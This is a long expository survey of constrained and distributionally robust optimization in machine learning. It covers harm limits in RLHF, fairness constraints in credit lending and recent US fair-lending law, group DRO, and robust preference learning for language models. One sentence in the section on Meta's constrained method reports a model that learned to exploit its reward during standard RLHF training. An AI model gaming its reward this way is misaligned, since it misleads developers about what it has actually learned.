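Most of the descriptions of training that leading developers published between 2022 and 2024 don't include a limit on expected harm. OpenAI's InstructGPT used one reward model, which learned the balance between helpfulness and safety from people's preferences. Anthropic also trained a single reward model in 2022, using separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepMind's Sparrow combined a preference score with a score for breaking written rules. OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 used a language model to check whether short statements about an answer were true, such as that a refusal is judgemental, and added the weighted results to the reward.

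Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is a borderline case. Its training used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The reward was the safety score whenever the request was risky or that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Chittepu and colleagues have classed this rule both as a constraint and, in 2026, as a heuristic mixture of rewards. The second description is more accurate, since the rule has a threshold but no limit that the finished model must meet.

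The clearest exception, also from Meta, is *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), which maximizes reward under two explicit constraints. Every answer must pass a set of judges, and the model may drift only a stated distance from its starting point. Some judges are simple programs that check a mathematical answer or run code. Others are language models that check for safety violations, factual errors or needless refusals.

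The reward is the estimated probability that an answer is better than a reference answer. An answer that fails any judge gets the minimum reward of 0, however good it is otherwise. In the two-action example, the risky action would earn 0, so the agent would always choose the safe one. Xu and colleagues returned to the constraint on individual answers that Dai and colleagues had given up. They also avoided the multiplier, which they considered hard to tune at scale. A reward of 0 strongly discourages breaking the rules, but a trained model can still do so. Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, violations become rarer as training continues.

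The researchers tested the method by training Llama 3.0 70B on chat, instruction following, reasoning, user engagement and harmful requests together. It improved results over a standard RLHF algorithm by 7.4% on a chat benchmark and 12.5% on a harder test of science and reasoning. The standard algorithm's coding scores dropped sharply during training as the model learned to exploit the reward, while the constrained method's scores kept rising. This was a research experiment, mostly on open data, and does not show how Meta trained any released product.

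Later uses of constrained training have often had little to do with harm. *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025) and *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) apply Meta's method to reasoning, and *LACONIC* (2026) uses a multiplier to limit the length of answers. A program can count words or check a sum far more reliably than it can recognize harm. Work on harm often uses small models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested Safe RLHF's objective on a model with 70 million parameters, a thousandth the size of the model in Meta's experiment.

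Published accounts suggest that leading developers have mostly handled safety with weighted rewards, written rules and classifiers, and that explicit constraints have remained experimental. These accounts may not describe how developers train their models today.

### Borrowed from Altman, rarely used by developers

Safe RLHF and its successors borrow their formulation from operations research. Dai and colleagues cite Altman, use his constrained Markov decision process model and solve it with a standard Lagrange multiplier method, and the later work builds on theirs. Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym also borrow the formulation.

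Meta's method draws on the formulation less directly, through earlier research on constrained reinforcement learning. It has a closer personal link to OR, because its lead author, Tengyu Xu, worked with Guanghui Lan, a professor of industrial and systems engineering, on a constrained method without multipliers published in 2021. OR deserves no credit for weighted rewards and safety classifiers, because developers could easily have arrived at them without it. In mainstream alignment work, the CMDP is a known option, but developers seem to use it little for limiting harm.

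## Fairness as a constraint on learning

A limit on average harm doesn't control who is harmed. A lender could wrongly refuse few applicants overall, yet most of those refused could come from one ethnic group. Fairness constraints limit how much some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, can differ between groups. Their best-known practical use is in US consumer lending, where federal agencies have recently withdrawn much of the legal pressure to use them.

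### Equal approvals and equal errors

Suppose a lender gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default. It has 100 applicants from each of two groups and estimates each applicant's chance of repaying.

| | Strong applicants | Weak applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60, with a repayment chance of 0.8 | 40, with a repayment chance of 0.3 |
| Group B | 30, with a repayment chance of 0.8 | 70, with a repayment chance of 0.4 |

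A loan to a strong applicant earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. A loan to a weak applicant loses an average of 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The lender therefore approves only the strong applicants, who make up 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and expects a profit of 54.

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(approval | group a) = P(approval), for every group a.

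*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender's ratio is only 50%.

Equalized odds compares people who have the same outcome:

P(approval | group a, outcome y) = P(approval | outcome y), for every group a and outcome y.

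In group A, 60 people would repay on average (48 strong and 12 weak), and the lender approves 48 of them, or 80%. In group B, 52 would repay, and the lender approves 24 of them, or 46%. Among those who would default, it approves 30% in A and 12.5% in B. A weaker rule, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among the people who would repay.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A lender could satisfy parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, while equalized odds always allows one. They also rejected hiding race from the model, because other data, such as an address, can reveal it.

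### The price of a smaller gap

Suppose the lender limits the gap in approval rates to 10 percentage points. Refusing a strong applicant in A costs 0.6, while approving a weak one in B costs 0.2, so the cheapest plan is to approve 20 more applicants in B. This raises B's approval rate to 50% and cuts the profit to 50. The Lagrange multiplier is 0.2 per point, which means that closing the gap by one more point lowers the profit by 0.2. Full parity would take another 10 approvals and leave a profit of 48.

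The loss of 4 out of 54, or 7.4%, is called the price of fairness. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis defined it in *Operations Research* in 2011 as the share of the total benefit that a fair plan gives up. According to *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026), their work covers a broad class of fairness goals in dividing resources. One is max-min fairness, which gives the worst-off party as much as possible. The three researchers proved that with ten parties who could each gain equally much alone, max-min fairness gives up at most 67% of the total benefit. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) continues this work.

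Their definition fits the lender, but their bounds don't apply, because they compared the benefit each party receives. Demographic parity compares approval rates, and a loan that someone can't repay may not be a benefit.

### A linear program with four unknowns

Hardt and colleagues don't retrain the model. They take its predictions as given and change how the lender acts on them. If the model sorts people from two groups into strong and weak, the new policy has only four unknowns: the probabilities of approving a strong or weak applicant from A (a₁ and a₂) and from B (b₁ and b₂). For the lender, the problem is to

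maximize 36a₁ − 16a₂ + 18b₁ − 14b₂

subject to

(48a₁ + 12a₂)/60 = (24b₁ + 28b₂)/52,

(12a₁ + 28a₂)/40 = (6b₁ + 42b₂)/48,

with every unknown between 0 and 1. The first constraint gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in both groups, and the second does so for people who would default. Both are linear, so this is an ordinary linear program.

The best solution approves 62.5% of the strong applicants in A, all the strong ones in B, and one in fourteen of the weak ones in B. In each group, half of those who would repay and 18.75% of those who would default get a loan. Profit falls to 39.5. Most of the loss comes from turning away an average of 22.5 strong applicants in A, which helps nobody in B. The lender can't identify good borrowers as well in B as in A, and equalized odds forces it to be equally inaccurate in both.

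Hardt and colleagues tested their definitions on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. Their hypothetical lender broke even on a group of borrowers if 82% of them did not default.

| Rule | Profit in the example | Share of maximum profit in the example | Share of maximum profit with the credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 54 | 100% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | 45.2 | 83.7% | 92.8% |
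| Equalized odds | 39.5 | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 48 | 88.9% | 69.8% |

No definition of fairness is always the cheapest. With the real scores, equal opportunity cost less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. In the example it costs more, because over half of the people in B who would repay look weak, and the lender has to approve 44 weak applicants to reach 80% of those who would repay. A single cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit with the real scores, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones.

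### A learner and a price-setter

The adjusted policy depends on each applicant's group, and US law generally forbids lenders from using race in this way. The policy may also be less accurate than a model trained with a fairness constraint. Agarwal and colleagues' method avoids both problems. It requires group data during training but not afterwards, and it works with any learning algorithm that can give some mistakes more weight than others.

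They write each fairness rule as a set of linear constraints and give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier. The problem then becomes a game. A learner chooses a classifier to minimize

error + the sum of each multiplier × the amount by which its constraint is exceeded,

and an opponent chooses the multipliers to maximize the same quantity. The game proceeds in rounds:

1. The opponent starts with equal multipliers on all the constraints.
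2. The program turns the multipliers into a fee or subsidy for approving each person. For demographic parity, approvals in a group with too many of them become more expensive, and approvals in the other group become cheaper.
3. The learning algorithm finds the best classifier at those prices. It needs no notion of fairness, since it sees only a list of people and costs.
4. The program averages all the classifiers so far, and does the same with the multipliers. If neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing its choice, the game stops.
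5. Otherwise the opponent raises the multipliers of the constraints that the latest classifier broke, lowers the others and returns to step 2.

The lender's gains and losses are equal, so the most profitable policy is also the one with the fewest wrong decisions. If the program charges 0.2 for each approval in A and pays 0.2 for each one in B, a weak applicant in B is worth exactly 0. At any lower price, the learner refuses all 70 weak applicants in B, leaving B's approval rate 30 points below A's, while at a slightly higher price it approves all 70, putting B's rate 40 points above A's. No fixed price by itself produces the right mixture, as with the agent that could take a risky action.

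The output is therefore a randomized classifier, which picks one of the learned classifiers at random for each applicant. In this example, it would use the strict one five times in seven and the lenient one twice in seven. That approves 20 of the 70 applicants on average and meets the 10-point limit. Neither classifier needs group membership as an input. The strict one can use a cutoff of 0.5, and the lenient one can use 0.35, which is low enough to approve the weak applicants from B but not those from A.

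Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds and apart from sampling error, the resulting classifier meets the constraints and is as accurate as any other that does. For the constraints, this error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples in a group, so the guarantee is about ten times looser for a group with 100 examples than for one with 10,000. This is unfortunate because the groups that need protection are often minorities. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

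Randomness is harder to defend to applicants, because two people with identical files can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a search over a grid of Lagrange multipliers that returns a single classifier, though it may be less accurate or break the constraint slightly. In the example, neither single classifier comes within 10 points, but real data usually allow many cutoffs in between. The grid becomes impractical with more groups, since with four it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

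### Results on four data sets

In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues predicted income from US census data, reoffending from criminal records, success in the bar exam, and whether people in a Dutch census had prestigious jobs. The data sets ranged from 7,918 to 60,420 people. The protected attribute was gender or race, and one version of the income data combined the two. They trained on three quarters of each data set and tested on the rest.

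Their method matched or beat the alternatives on nearly every comparison. The adjustment by Hardt and colleagues brought disparities close to zero but sometimes made more errors than the new method at the same level of fairness. Giving some training examples extra weight often left large disparities, and changing the labels of borderline examples often reduced accuracy without improving fairness. Almost every method could greatly reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy, with the Dutch census data as the main exception.

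These results suggest that fairness constraints often reduce performance only slightly, but all four tasks used standard research data sets and simple classifiers. The reduction was much larger in the credit-score study, partly because a bad loan cost the lender several times as much as turning down a good one.

The code became part of Fairlearn, an open-source Python library that Microsoft described in a 2020 technical report. Two of the method's inventors, Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach, co-wrote that report. Fairlearn also includes a version of the adjustment by Hardt and colleagues, so a developer can try either method with a few lines of code. Newer research on the trade-off, such as *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), still cites both the method and the library.

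### Rules that conflict

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, wrongly predicted reoffending far more often for Black people than for white people. The score's developer replied that a given rating meant about the same risk for both groups. Two papers soon showed that both claims could be true.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups repay at equal rates or the score predicts perfectly. The first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay in each group. The second is that people who repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who default do too. The lender's scores are calibrated but fail the second condition, because the average score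 of people who would repay is 0.70 in group A and 0.58 in group B.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed the conflict for yes-or-no decisions with one identity. If p is the share of a group that would repay and v is the share of its approved applicants who do, then

approval rate among defaulters = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × approval rate among repayers.

Suppose 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups, and half of those who would repay get a loan. Since the share of applicants who would repay, p, is 0.60 in A and 0.52 in B, the approval rate among those who would default has to be 18.75% in A and 13.5% in B. Making these approval rates equal means letting one of the other two rates differ between the groups. Under the equalized-odds policy above, for example, 80% of approved applicants in A repay, but only 74% in B.

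A better algorithm can't remove this conflict. Agarwal and colleagues concede that their guarantees become vacuous if a user asks for contradictory definitions of fairness, and calibration doesn't fit their type of constraint at all. A user can still limit each gap without eliminating it, and the multipliers show how much each limit reduces accuracy, but someone has to decide which inequality matters most.

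### Loans that hurt the borrower

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues examined what happens to applicants after the decision. In their credit simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A strong applicant in the example gains 30 points on average from a loan, while a weak applicant in B loses 60.

Without a constraint, the lender's 30 loans in B raise that group's average score by 9 points. With the 20 additional loans, the average instead falls by 3 points. In this example, it falls by 9 under full parity and by about 17 under equal opportunity. Liu and colleagues proved that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can harm the group they are meant to protect, even when an unconstrained lender would have helped it.

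This is a serious objection to parity as a goal, but a weaker one to constraints. The lender could add a constraint that B's average score must not fall, which would allow up to 15 extra loans. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules do better when the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay. If the weak applicants in B really had a repayment chance of 0.7, the extra loans would help both them and the lender. (A designer could also drop parity and protect the worst-off group directly.)

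### One cutoff for everyone

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, 2018) goes further, arguing that a decision-maker with accurate estimates of risk should treat people with equal risk equally. The lender in the example already does this by approving everyone with a repayment chance above 50%. Its error rates differ between the groups because more people in B fall below the cutoff, and they would differ even if the lender knew nothing about the groups. Equalized odds would make the lender refuse strong applicants in A while lending to weak ones in B, which is hard to justify to the people it refuses.

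Their argument is convincing if the estimates are accurate and use all the relevant information, but they often leave some of it out. Twenty-eight of the 70 weak applicants in B would repay, and better data, such as records of rent payments, might identify them. With a single cutoff, the lender can refuse all 70. A constraint on error rates lowers the lender's profit when it can't tell who would repay, which gives it a reason to collect better data. Hardt and colleagues call this moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker. Corbett-Davies and Goel also want better data, but they would rather improve the estimates directly than force error rates to match.

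Past records can be biased. Arrests, for example, depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A parity constraint may partly offset this bias but can't measure it.

Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit on their own approach. In one of their cases, a score uses race, or a stand-in such as the language someone speaks at home, to improve its predictions. In the other, it uses only income, which directly determines repayment but differs between races. Only the first looks like profiling, but both can produce exactly the same statistics on scores, race and repayment, so no test based on those statistics can distinguish them. Fairness measures are therefore more useful for finding decisions to investigate than for certifying a model as fair, and Hardt and colleagues recommend using them that way.

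### Lending and the law

US lenders have mostly swapped the objective and the constraint, minimizing disparity while keeping performance above a floor. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking policy that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal if it lacks a good business reason, or if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Lenders therefore train many versions of a model and look for one that predicts about as well with smaller gaps between groups. If the lender in the example required a profit of at least 52, it could approve 10 more people in B and reduce the gap to 20 points.

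Some companies specialize in this work. BLDS provides statistical analysis to banks and government agencies, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported that its examiners had used open-source tools to search for fairer versions of lenders' credit models.

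The CFPB has since reversed its position. Its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included a disparate-impact test since 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*). On April 22, 2026, it removed that test and declared that the act doesn't recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on July 21. BLDS, SolasAI and two advocacy groups had sued in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Two other organizations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate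 impact*).

Mortgage lenders still face some legal pressure because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* reports that the US housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its own rules on such claims and leave the matter to the courts. Fourteen state attorneys general affirmed in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 AI law in May with one that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, 2026, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*). The Justice Department had argued that the earlier law was unconstitutional because it required AI companies to prevent unintentional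 disparate impact.

Lenders may still search for fairer models, but many now have less reason to. One plaintiff, the National Fair Housing Alliance, alleges that its work with lenders on disparate impact will stop, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The alliance needs to show such harm to sue, so its claim isn't neutral evidence. But the claim fits the field's history, because the demand for fairness constraints came largely from the law.

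### Language models

Fairness constraints assume a decision with a few possible results and a known group for each person. A chatbot writes free text, usually without knowing the user's race, so an approval rate has no obvious equivalent. The constraints fit better when a company uses a language model to screen loan or job applications. The adjustment by Hardt and colleagues needs only the model's decisions, so it would work on a language model as well as on a credit score.

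Explicit fairness constraints appear to play little part in how leading developers train general-purpose models, and developers have mostly measured and treated bias in other ways. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 2 make decisions in 70 kinds of situation, including loans and job offers, and varied only the age, gender and race of the person described. They found both favourable and unfavourable treatment of some groups, and reduced it considerably by adding instructions, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Their method compares answers about otherwise identical people, so it wouldn't detect a gap like the lender's, which comes from real differences in the applicants' files. Instructions are much easier to add than a constraint on training, but they set no limit on the remaining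 gap. A Seldonian algorithm could at least test whether a model stays within such a limit before release.

### Borrowed tools and a separate idea of price

The reduction by Agarwal and colleagues is a borrowed formulation, but less of it comes from OR than in Safe RLHF, which took a complete model from Altman. Agarwal and colleagues used Lagrange multipliers and a theorem from R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis* (1970), a standard work in optimization. The method for solving the game came from machine learning. Hardt and colleagues also borrowed a formulation, since their central result is a linear program, but by 2016 linear programming was common knowledge far outside OR. The definitions of fairness came from computer science, statistics and law.

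Work on the price of fairness developed in parallel. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis published the idea five years before Hardt and colleagues compared profits under different rules, but Hardt and colleagues don't cite it. This work counts as AI safety only in the broad sense, and fairness constraints have so far made no notable contribution to mainstream alignment work on language models.

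## Distributionally robust optimization and the worst-served group

A lender can satisfy a parity constraint by treating the better-off group worse, which helps nobody. An alternative is to minimize the loss of whichever group fares worst. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) generalizes this idea. It is robust optimization in which the probability distribution of the data is uncertain, for example because the mix of people who will use a system is unknown. Machine learning researchers first applied DRO to simple models and image classifiers, and later to language models.

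### The worst average in a set

Where ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training data, DRO minimizes the worst average over a set U of distributions:

minimize over θ the [ maximum over Q in U of the average loss(θ) under Q ].

Suppose 90% of an assistant's users have a loss of 0.1 and the other 10% have a loss of 1.0. The average loss is only 0.19 because few users are badly served. Let U contain every distribution that weights each user at most five times as heavily as before. The worst distribution in U raises the badly served users' share of the total weight from 10% to 50%, which raises the average loss to 0.55. This is also the average loss of the worst-off 20% of users, half of whom have a loss of 1.0 and half a loss of 0.1. That average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst 20%. CVaR is a special case of DRO. For the worst fraction α, the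 set allows each weight to grow by a factor of up to 1/α.

Designers who know the two groups and want the assistant to work for any mix of them would evaluate it on the worst mix, which contains only badly served users and has a loss of 1.0. A second model might have losses of 0.2 for the large group and 0.4 for the small one. Its average loss is slightly higher, at 0.22, but its CVaR is 0.30 and its worst-group loss is 0.4. Ordinary training would favor the first model, and either robust objective would favor the second.

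Many uncertainty sets use a divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (new weight ÷ old weight − 1)². The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. The worst-case distribution in a KL set multiplies each example's weight by e^(loss/τ), where a smaller τ corresponds to a larger set.

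| Uncertainty set | What the worst case can do | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | Nothing | 0.19 |
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | Move 20% of the weight from some users to others | 0.37 |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | Reweight users within a limit on the average squared change | 0.46 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | Count any user up to five times | 0.55 |
| Two known groups | Mix the groups in any proportion | 1.00 |

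Chi-squared and KL sets only reweight examples that the data already contain. A set based on transport distance, also called Wasserstein distance, can include new ones. This distance measures how much probability has to move and how far, so a small radius allows examples that differ slightly from the real ones. (If every example could move by up to the same fixed distance, the result would be the worst-case problem behind adversarial training.)

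### From inventories to unknown groups

Herbert Scarf posed an early problem of this kind in 1958. He asked how much stock a business should order if it knows only the mean and variance of demand, and chose the order with the best expected profit under the worst distribution that fits them. In 2000 R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, who were studying financial portfolios, showed how to optimize CVaR without first working out which cases are the worst:

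CVaR = minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(0, loss − η) ].

For the assistant, the best η is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 + 5 × 0.09 = 0.55. In 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal, Dick den Hertog and colleagues showed in *Management Science* how to efficiently solve robust problems with divergence sets.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues applied these sets to a fairness problem in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). Users who get poor results may stop using a system. Their group then supplies less data, and the next version serves it even worse. Developers often can't measure this because they don't know who belongs to which group.

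DRO with a chi-squared set can protect such a group without identifying it. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that if every group makes up at least a share α of users, the worst average over a set with radius (1/α − 1)² is at least as high as any group's loss. Lowering that worst average therefore limits the loss of every group. Their training objective resembles the formula for CVaR, except that it squares the losses above η:

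η + C × √(average of max(0, loss − η)²),

where C depends on α. The bound can be loose. With α at 10% the radius is 81, although a radius of 9 already includes the distribution that contains only the small group.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and the rest in Standard American English. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets with one version of the system and rated it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. For Standard American English, both fell slightly. The workers didn't necessarily write in the dialect they were retyping, so the ratings are only a rough guide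 to what its speakers would think.

Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans or criminal justice. The people with the highest losses may not be the group that has suffered discrimination, so a designer who wants to protect a particular group has to name it.

### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did name the groups. They were concerned with spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold for most of the training data but not in general. In their Waterbirds data set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Combining two kinds of bird with two backgrounds gives four groups, and group DRO minimizes the highest average loss among them. The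 training algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight, and return to step 2.

If two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.0 and η is 1, one update for each group changes their weights from 50% each to 29% and 71%. A second pair of updates at the same losses changes them to 14% and 86%. As the network improves on the second group, that group's loss falls and its weight grows more slowly. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found was sometimes unstable. The gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.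 Sagawa and colleagues used a 2009 result by Arkadi Nemirovski and colleagues to prove that it converges when the loss is convex, but a neural network's loss isn't convex.

They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men, and MultiNLI, in which a network judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Pairs containing words such as "never" are often but not always contradictions. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, including results for a simpler method that samples every group equally often.

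| Data set | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. Equal sampling did worst on MultiNLI because some groups are harder to learn than others, and group DRO adjusts for difficulty as well as size.

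### Why large networks needed regularization

Group DRO did much worse at first. With standard settings, it correctly classified 41.1% of the worst group in CelebA, the same as ordinary training. It gained less than a point on MultiNLI, and Waterbirds was the only dataset where it helped much. Large networks can fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones. The training loss is then close to zero for every group, so a network that minimizes the average loss also minimizes the worst group's loss. The failure appeared only on new images, because the network had memorized the few blond men in its training data without learning to recognize others.

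Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. For CelebA, they raised the usual penalty on large weights a thousandfold. The network then had to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determined which ones. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training, which let the errors fall on the rare group, reached only 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect, and it also worked on MultiNLI, where the larger penalty did not.

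A further correction adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the designer chooses. This puts more weight on small groups in training, because the model usually performs much worse on new data from these groups than on their training data. On Waterbirds, the correction raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

DRO theory specifies which loss to minimize on the training data, but for a large network most of the difficulty is in generalizing to new data. An OR researcher with a fixed set of scenarios doesn't face this problem in the same form, because a single decision can rarely be fitted to each scenario separately.

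### Throwing data away

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with two simple methods. One samples every group equally often. The other discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. The paper also added a fourth data set, CivilComments, in which a network has to recognize toxic comments, including comments that mention a religion, race or gender.

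Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four data sets, was 80.5% for group DRO, 78.8% for discarding data and 78.4% for equal sampling. The differences between the three methods were within the margin of error except on MultiNLI, where group DRO scored 78.0% and the next best method 69.6%. Discarding data took 5 minutes per pass through the training set, compared with 39 minutes for group DRO.

Ordinary training also did much better than before, scoring 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and data set, so some of group DRO's original advantage probably came from comparing it with poorly tuned ordinary training. The result on MultiNLI remains good evidence that adaptive weights can help when groups differ in difficulty.

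Group labels mattered most for choosing the final model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy on the validation data (examples set aside for this choice), worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also used group labels to choose the final version of every method it compared, even those that train without them. Group DRO needs group labels for the training data too, and such labels are often unavailable in practice, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

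Newer methods need fewer group labels. In a comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), MAPLE, which uses group labels only for the validation data, came within a point of group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA but was 5 to 6 points behind on the two text tasks. Group labels don't help if the people or images within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) addresses this by allowing for uncertainty within each group as well as in the mix of groups.

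### Choosing what a language model reads

A language model's training text comes from many sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, and developers have to decide how much of each to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to choose these proportions in *DoReMi*, treating each source as a group.

DoReMi minimizes the worst excess loss. A model's excess loss is its loss minus that of a reference model. Minimizing the worst raw loss would be a mistake, because some text is hard to predict however much of it a model trains on. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 on legal text and 2.0 on film dialogue, while the reference model's losses are 2.9 and 1.5. Legal text has the higher loss, but dialogue has the higher excess loss (0.5 versus 0.1) and so more room for improvement.

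Xie and colleagues first trained a small reference model with 280 million parameters. They then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO and recorded the average weight of each source during training. They used these weights to choose the training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

They tested this on the Pile, a public collection with 22 sources. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. The large model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on five tests than one trained on the original mix, and matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted text from every source better, including sources whose share had fallen. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy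 and very hard text needs few examples, which leaves room for text of medium difficulty that also helps the model learn the rest.

The weights are less stable than these results suggest. When the small models had 1 billion parameters, the method favoured a different collection of web pages. On GLaM, a data set with only eight sources, one round performed about as well as weighting the sources equally. A second round performed as well as weights that developers had tuned on the test tasks.

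Later work adjusts the mix of data sources during training. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, list several such methods, including one that adjusts each batch's composition based on current losses and another that treats the choice of source as a multi-armed bandit problem. They point out that these methods, unlike DRO, set no explicit limit on how far the target distribution may be from the training data.

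DoReMi applied DRO successfully to a large language model, but its purpose was to train better models with less compute, not to make them safer. More even performance across data sources could help people who write in unusual ways, though Xie and colleagues didn't test for that.

### Robust learning from preferences

People who use a language model may have different preferences from the people whose judgements trained it. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams applied DRO to this problem, in both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

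*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) defines the uncertainty set as all distributions of preference data within a given KL or transport distance of the training data. In practice, the KL version changes training only slightly. In each round it multiplies the weight of every comparison by e^(loss/τ), so the model learns more from comparisons it gets wrong. The transport version adds a penalty when a small change in the input would change the loss a lot.

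The researchers trained the small model GPT-2 on preferences for text that expressed mostly fear, then tested it on preferences that shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO got steadily worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions remained stable. In another test, they trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity. The robust versions scored higher than ordinary DPO on all five qualities tested, including three that were not used in training.

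Xu and colleagues evaluated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general tests of ability. The KL version with τ at 0.01 raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. A mathematics score of 0.03 is so low that ordinary DPO may have damaged the model, in which case part of the gain came from avoiding that damage.

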